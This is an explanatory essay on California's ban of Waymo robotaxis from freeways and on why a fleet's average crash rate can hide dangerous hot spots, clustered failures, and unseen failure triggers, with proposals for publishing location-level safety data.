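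The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Burlingame incident to November 5, while accounts of Waymo's recall date it to November 9. The incident is evidence against Waymo's November 6 software change only if the later date is right.

To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has set no timetable. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

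### Why both can be right

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so the crash record doesn't cover the roads the order is about.

The crash rate also doesn't count a car that drives between the cones and leaves without touching anything, however close it came to a worker. The DMV was judging what might happen if cars kept doing this.

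Even a record that covered every road and every kind of failure could look good while one place was very dangerous. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles on ordinary roads. One ramp, a tenth of a mile long, accounts for 1 in 100,000 of the fleet's miles, and the cars crash there on 1 pass in 1,000. In a million miles, the fleet drives 10 miles on the ramp in 100 passes and has an average of 0.1 crashes there. The ramp raises the fleet's crash rate by only 10%, from 1 to 1.1 per million miles.

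Like the commuter at the highway split, someone who rides over the ramp 500 times a year faces far more risk than the average suggests:

Chance of at least one crash on the ramp = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If the same person also travels 12,000 miles a year on ordinary roads, the chance of a crash there is only about 1.2%.

The ramp would also be hard to notice in the fleet's overall crash rate. If human drivers had 5.5 crashes per million miles, the fleet's advantage would fall from 82% to 80%. Chance variation would hide a 10% rise until the fleet had driven about 400 million miles. But an analyst who sorted crashes by location would notice the ramp much sooner. After 30 million miles, the fleet would have had about three crashes there, compared with an expected 0.0003 on an ordinary stretch with the same traffic.

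### How an average can mislead

#### A few people bear most of the risk

The fleet's average crash rate is a poor guide to the risk for the commuter on the ramp, and a worse one for a road worker. Road workers are exposed to every car that enters their closure, and safe driving elsewhere does not protect them.

#### Severe outcomes are rare

If each entry into a closure had a 26% chance of causing an injury, ten cars would still enter without hurting anyone about one time in 20. A short record without injuries therefore can't show that entering a closure is safe.

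The same problem applies to deaths. At the US rate of about one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause fewer than four deaths in the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

#### Exposure changes when a service expands

If a new airport route raised the ramp's share of the fleet's miles from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the fleet's crash rate would rise from 1.1 to 2 per million miles, even though the software and the ramp had not changed.

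Waymo's freeway service was a real change of this kind. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo could not tell from years of safe driving on streets how its cars would handle a closed freeway lane. Snow may be the next such change, since Waymo says its comparison covers no city with much snow.

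A fault in new software can also be hard to see in Waymo's figures, because they combine all its releases. If a bad release doubled the crash rate for nine weeks in a fleet driving two million miles a week, those 18 million miles would raise the average over 271 million miles by less than 7%. Waymo combines releases because smaller groups of miles give less certain results.

#### Failures arrive together

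The usual confidence intervals assume that events are independent. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes. If these were seven independent events, the expected number of cars doing this in a similar period could plausibly be from about 3 to 14. If one badly marked closure caused all seven, there was only one independent event and the range becomes 0.2 to 39.

A simple formula gives the number of independent events that would carry about as much information:

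Effective number = (total failures)²/(sum of the squared cluster sizes)

The 13 spring entries came in groups of 1, 5 and 7. If each day's entries had a single cause, the effective number is 13²/(1² + 5² + 7²), or about 2.3, so the 13 entries would provide little more information about the long-term rate than two independent ones.

This probably matters much less for Waymo's injury figures. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, the automated car was hit about eight times as often as it hit the other vehicle. Many of these crashes therefore involve mistakes by different human drivers, who don't share software. Clustering is a bigger problem for forecasts, because one bad update could cause many crashes in a fleet whose past crashes were independent.

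### Koopman and Widen's case against relying on net risk

Net risk is total harm divided by total use, such as crashes per million miles. Many companies and some regulators ask only that an automated car's net risk be lower than a human driver's, a condition called positive risk balance. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that this condition is necessary but not enough.

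Some of their objections are about measurement. The human average includes drunk drivers, old cars and dangerous rural roads, so a new robotaxi on city streets may look safer partly because its task is easier. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose a company fits its cars with automatic emergency braking, which makes them much safer, then adds a computer driver that makes them somewhat less safe. The cars are still safer than human-driven cars on average, many of which lack such braking, but they would be even safer with a human driver.

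When Koopman and Widen wrote, each robotaxi company had driven perhaps one to three million miles, far too few to estimate a death rate. Waymo has since driven enough to estimate its injury rate on the streets where it drives, but not its death rate. Its location adjustment partly corrects for differences between the roads being compared.

Their other objections would remain even if the measurements were perfect. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. They expect the public to reject both outcomes.

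In the school bus example, risk shifts from one group to another. Koopman and Widen think this is unlikely to be acceptable if harm rises for an identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one such as road workers. The stop sign example is about negligence. Courts don't usually excuse drivers for running a stop sign just because their record is otherwise excellent, and Koopman and Widen think a computer driver should meet the same standard.

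They also expect objections when crashes follow a pattern that a company could remove at reasonable cost, even if its cars are safer overall. This objection is the most relevant to hot spots, because once a company knows that its cars fail on a particular ramp, it could prevent further crashes there.

*Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman, also predicts that people will judge each bad crash by asking whether they would have avoided it themselves, and will give the company little credit for crashes that never happened. That may well be right, but it concerns what people will accept, and a public that judges crash by crash could reject a system that saves many lives.

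### What the total gets right

Crashes at a hot spot count toward the fleet's total, so ten ramps like the one in the example would double its crash rate. All of Waymo's hot spots on surface streets together can't account for more than its total of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The average can hide a few hot spots that cause crashes, or many that have not yet caused an injury, but not a large number that regularly hurt people.

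Human drivers have hot spots too. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) describes a stretch of California freeway, with an on-ramp and an off-ramp about 100 metres apart, that had more than 80 crashes in ten years. If a regulator compared a robotaxi's worst ramp with the human average, the robotaxi would look unfairly bad.

Averages also protect against anecdotes. A video of a robotaxi trying to pass the police can reach millions of people, but nobody films the crashes that robotaxis avoid. Without a count of miles and crashes, people would judge which system was more dangerous by the most widely shared failure.

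Finally, removing a safer system can hurt people. By Waymo's figures, moving a million miles of street driving from its cars to average human drivers would cause roughly three more injury crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation study that found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

This is a strong argument against banning a whole service, but it has little bearing on whether to leave a known hot spot open. In the example, closing the ramp to the fleet would prevent 0.1 crashes per million miles and reduce the company's mileage by 1 in 100,000. Replacing the fleet with human drivers, who have 5.5 crashes per million miles, would add 4.4 crashes per million miles. Someone who cares only about total crashes should therefore keep the fleet and close the ramp, as long as the detour is not more dangerous.

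California's order is closer to closing the ramp, since it left Waymo's street service alone. Any harm from the order is hard to estimate without a published crash rate for Waymo on freeways. Some passengers will switch to human drivers, and others will take a slower route through streets with more intersections and pedestrians. If freeway driving is much safer per mile, the order could increase crashes while protecting road workers. Koopman and Widen would still have a reason to support it, because the workers are an identifiable group facing a hazard that Waymo may be able to fix.

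### Waymo's safety case

Waymo uses a *safety case*, rather than its crash record, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is free of unreasonable risk. Waymo sorts the possible hazards into categories, sets criteria for each and checks them before release. The checks cover the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and how the company runs the service.

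Some of this evidence comes from simulated crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human who is always watching the road, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

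Other parts do not depend on crash counts. An outside auditor reviewed Waymo's remote assistance, and independent reviewers examine whether its approval process is appropriate.

A safety case can cover a closed freeway lane before any car has encountered one, which a crash rate can't do. But it covers only hazards that somebody has thought of and tested well enough. Waymo used this kind of process, and its cars still drove past school buses and into closed lanes. Judging safety therefore requires crash statistics, a safety case, and a record of failures that did not end in a crash.

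### Measures to publish beside the average

#### The worst places

A company could publish failure rates for its worst stretches of road, with a range for each. Three crashes in 3,000 passes over the ramp give a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. In a long list, some stretches will rank among the worst by bad luck, so the company should also run a hot-spot test like those for red-light running.

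Most places have too few crashes for this, so analysts need to count events that happen more often. On the California freeway with the two ramps, the rate of hard braking was more than 70 times the state's freeway average, so analysts could have used it to identify the place without waiting for 80 crashes. Hard braking would be less useful for closed lanes, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure may drive in without braking hard.

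Waymo already publishes its crash locations and the miles it drives in each half-square-mile cell. Outsiders can use these to calculate a crash rate for each cell, which few other companies make possible. But a cell that size can contain dozens of intersections, so a high crash rate at one ramp could still go unnoticed in the cell's average.

#### Repeated failures

Two fleets can have the same failure rate for different reasons. Suppose each has 20 failures in 10 million miles. In one fleet, each failure has a different trigger, while in the other, all 20 have the same trigger. The second fleet's problem is probably easier to fix, but it suggests that the company was slow to act after the first failure.

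For each known trigger, a company could publish the number of encounters and failures before and after its fix. These numbers are missing from the dispute over Waymo's school bus update. A failure after the fix deserves more attention than an earlier one, because it means the fix was incomplete or the engineers misunderstood the cause.

#### Triggers that nobody has seen yet

Engineers can also estimate how many failures will come from unknown triggers. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after the British codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If *N* is the number of recorded failures and *N*₁ is the number of triggers that appear exactly once among them, then:

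Chance that the next failure has a new trigger ≈ *N*₁/*N*

Suppose a company has recorded 200 failures, and 30 triggers appear only once. Then an estimated 15% (30/200) of the next failures will have a trigger the company has never seen.

To understand why this works, imagine removing one failure from the list and asking whether its trigger appears anywhere else. For 30 of the 200 failures it does not, so each of those would have been a surprise if it had come last. If trigger *i* causes a share *pᵢ* of all failures, the mathematics agrees:

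Expected value of *N*₁/*N* = sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that a given failure has trigger *i* and none of the other *N* − 1 failures do. The sum is therefore the chance that the last failure on the list has a trigger not seen before. The next failure is very slightly less likely to have a new trigger, because one more failure comes before it.

The estimate is itself uncertain. If another 15 triggers had appeared exactly twice, a standard formula would give a 95% range of roughly 8% to 22%.

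The result also means that even if the company fixed every trigger on its list perfectly, about 15% of the original failures would remain if nothing else changed. If the fleet had been failing 20 times per million miles, it would still fail about three times per million, each time because of something the engineers had not seen before.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- **Independent failures.** If one unusual closure misleads seven cars, its trigger appears seven times instead of once. The company should count that night as one failure, or the estimate will be too low.
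- **A stable mix.** The next failures must come from the same roads and software as the recorded ones. A company that has just begun driving on freeways can't use its list from city streets.
- **Consistent labels.** If engineers label every closure as a separate trigger, many triggers will appear once and the estimate will be high. If they use "construction zone" for all of them, it will be low.
- **Complete records.** The estimate covers only the kinds of failure that the company detects.

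It also doesn't indicate severity, so a new trigger could cause a scratch or a death. The forecasts for language models instead estimated how likely the worst unseen prompt was to produce a bad answer.

### What companies have to report about location

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025, removed the address and ZIP code from the form. NHTSA restored the ZIP code that September, according to Waymo, but a ZIP code covers too large an area to identify a ramp.

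Waymo still includes the address in its description of each crash. NHTSA removes it before publishing the report, but Waymo then publishes the location itself. A system that depends on written descriptions is unreliable because companies leave things out. Jang looked at 512 crashes for which another part of the form named a police agency, and in at least 46% of them, the description didn't mention the agency.

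The amendment also lets companies report fewer crashes. A crash without injuries now counts only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, involves a single vehicle, or involves the automated car hitting something. A car that enters a closed lane and leaves without crashing meets none of these conditions. NHTSA can demand coordinates for such incidents during an investigation, as it did from Tesla, but by then it already suspects a problem.

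California's updated rules go further in some respects. According to Sierra Daily News, they include broader data reporting and let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that automated cars must not enter. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that officials can direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

Officials use these zones to send location data to companies, which could help at a fire or a long emergency closure. The zones would help less with a rolling roadblock, since a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes. They also don't show regulators where cars have failed before.

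To run its own hot-spot tests, a regulator would need to know how many times vehicles passed each place and the coordinates of all failures, including those that did not end in a crash. Even total mileage is currently hard to get. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.
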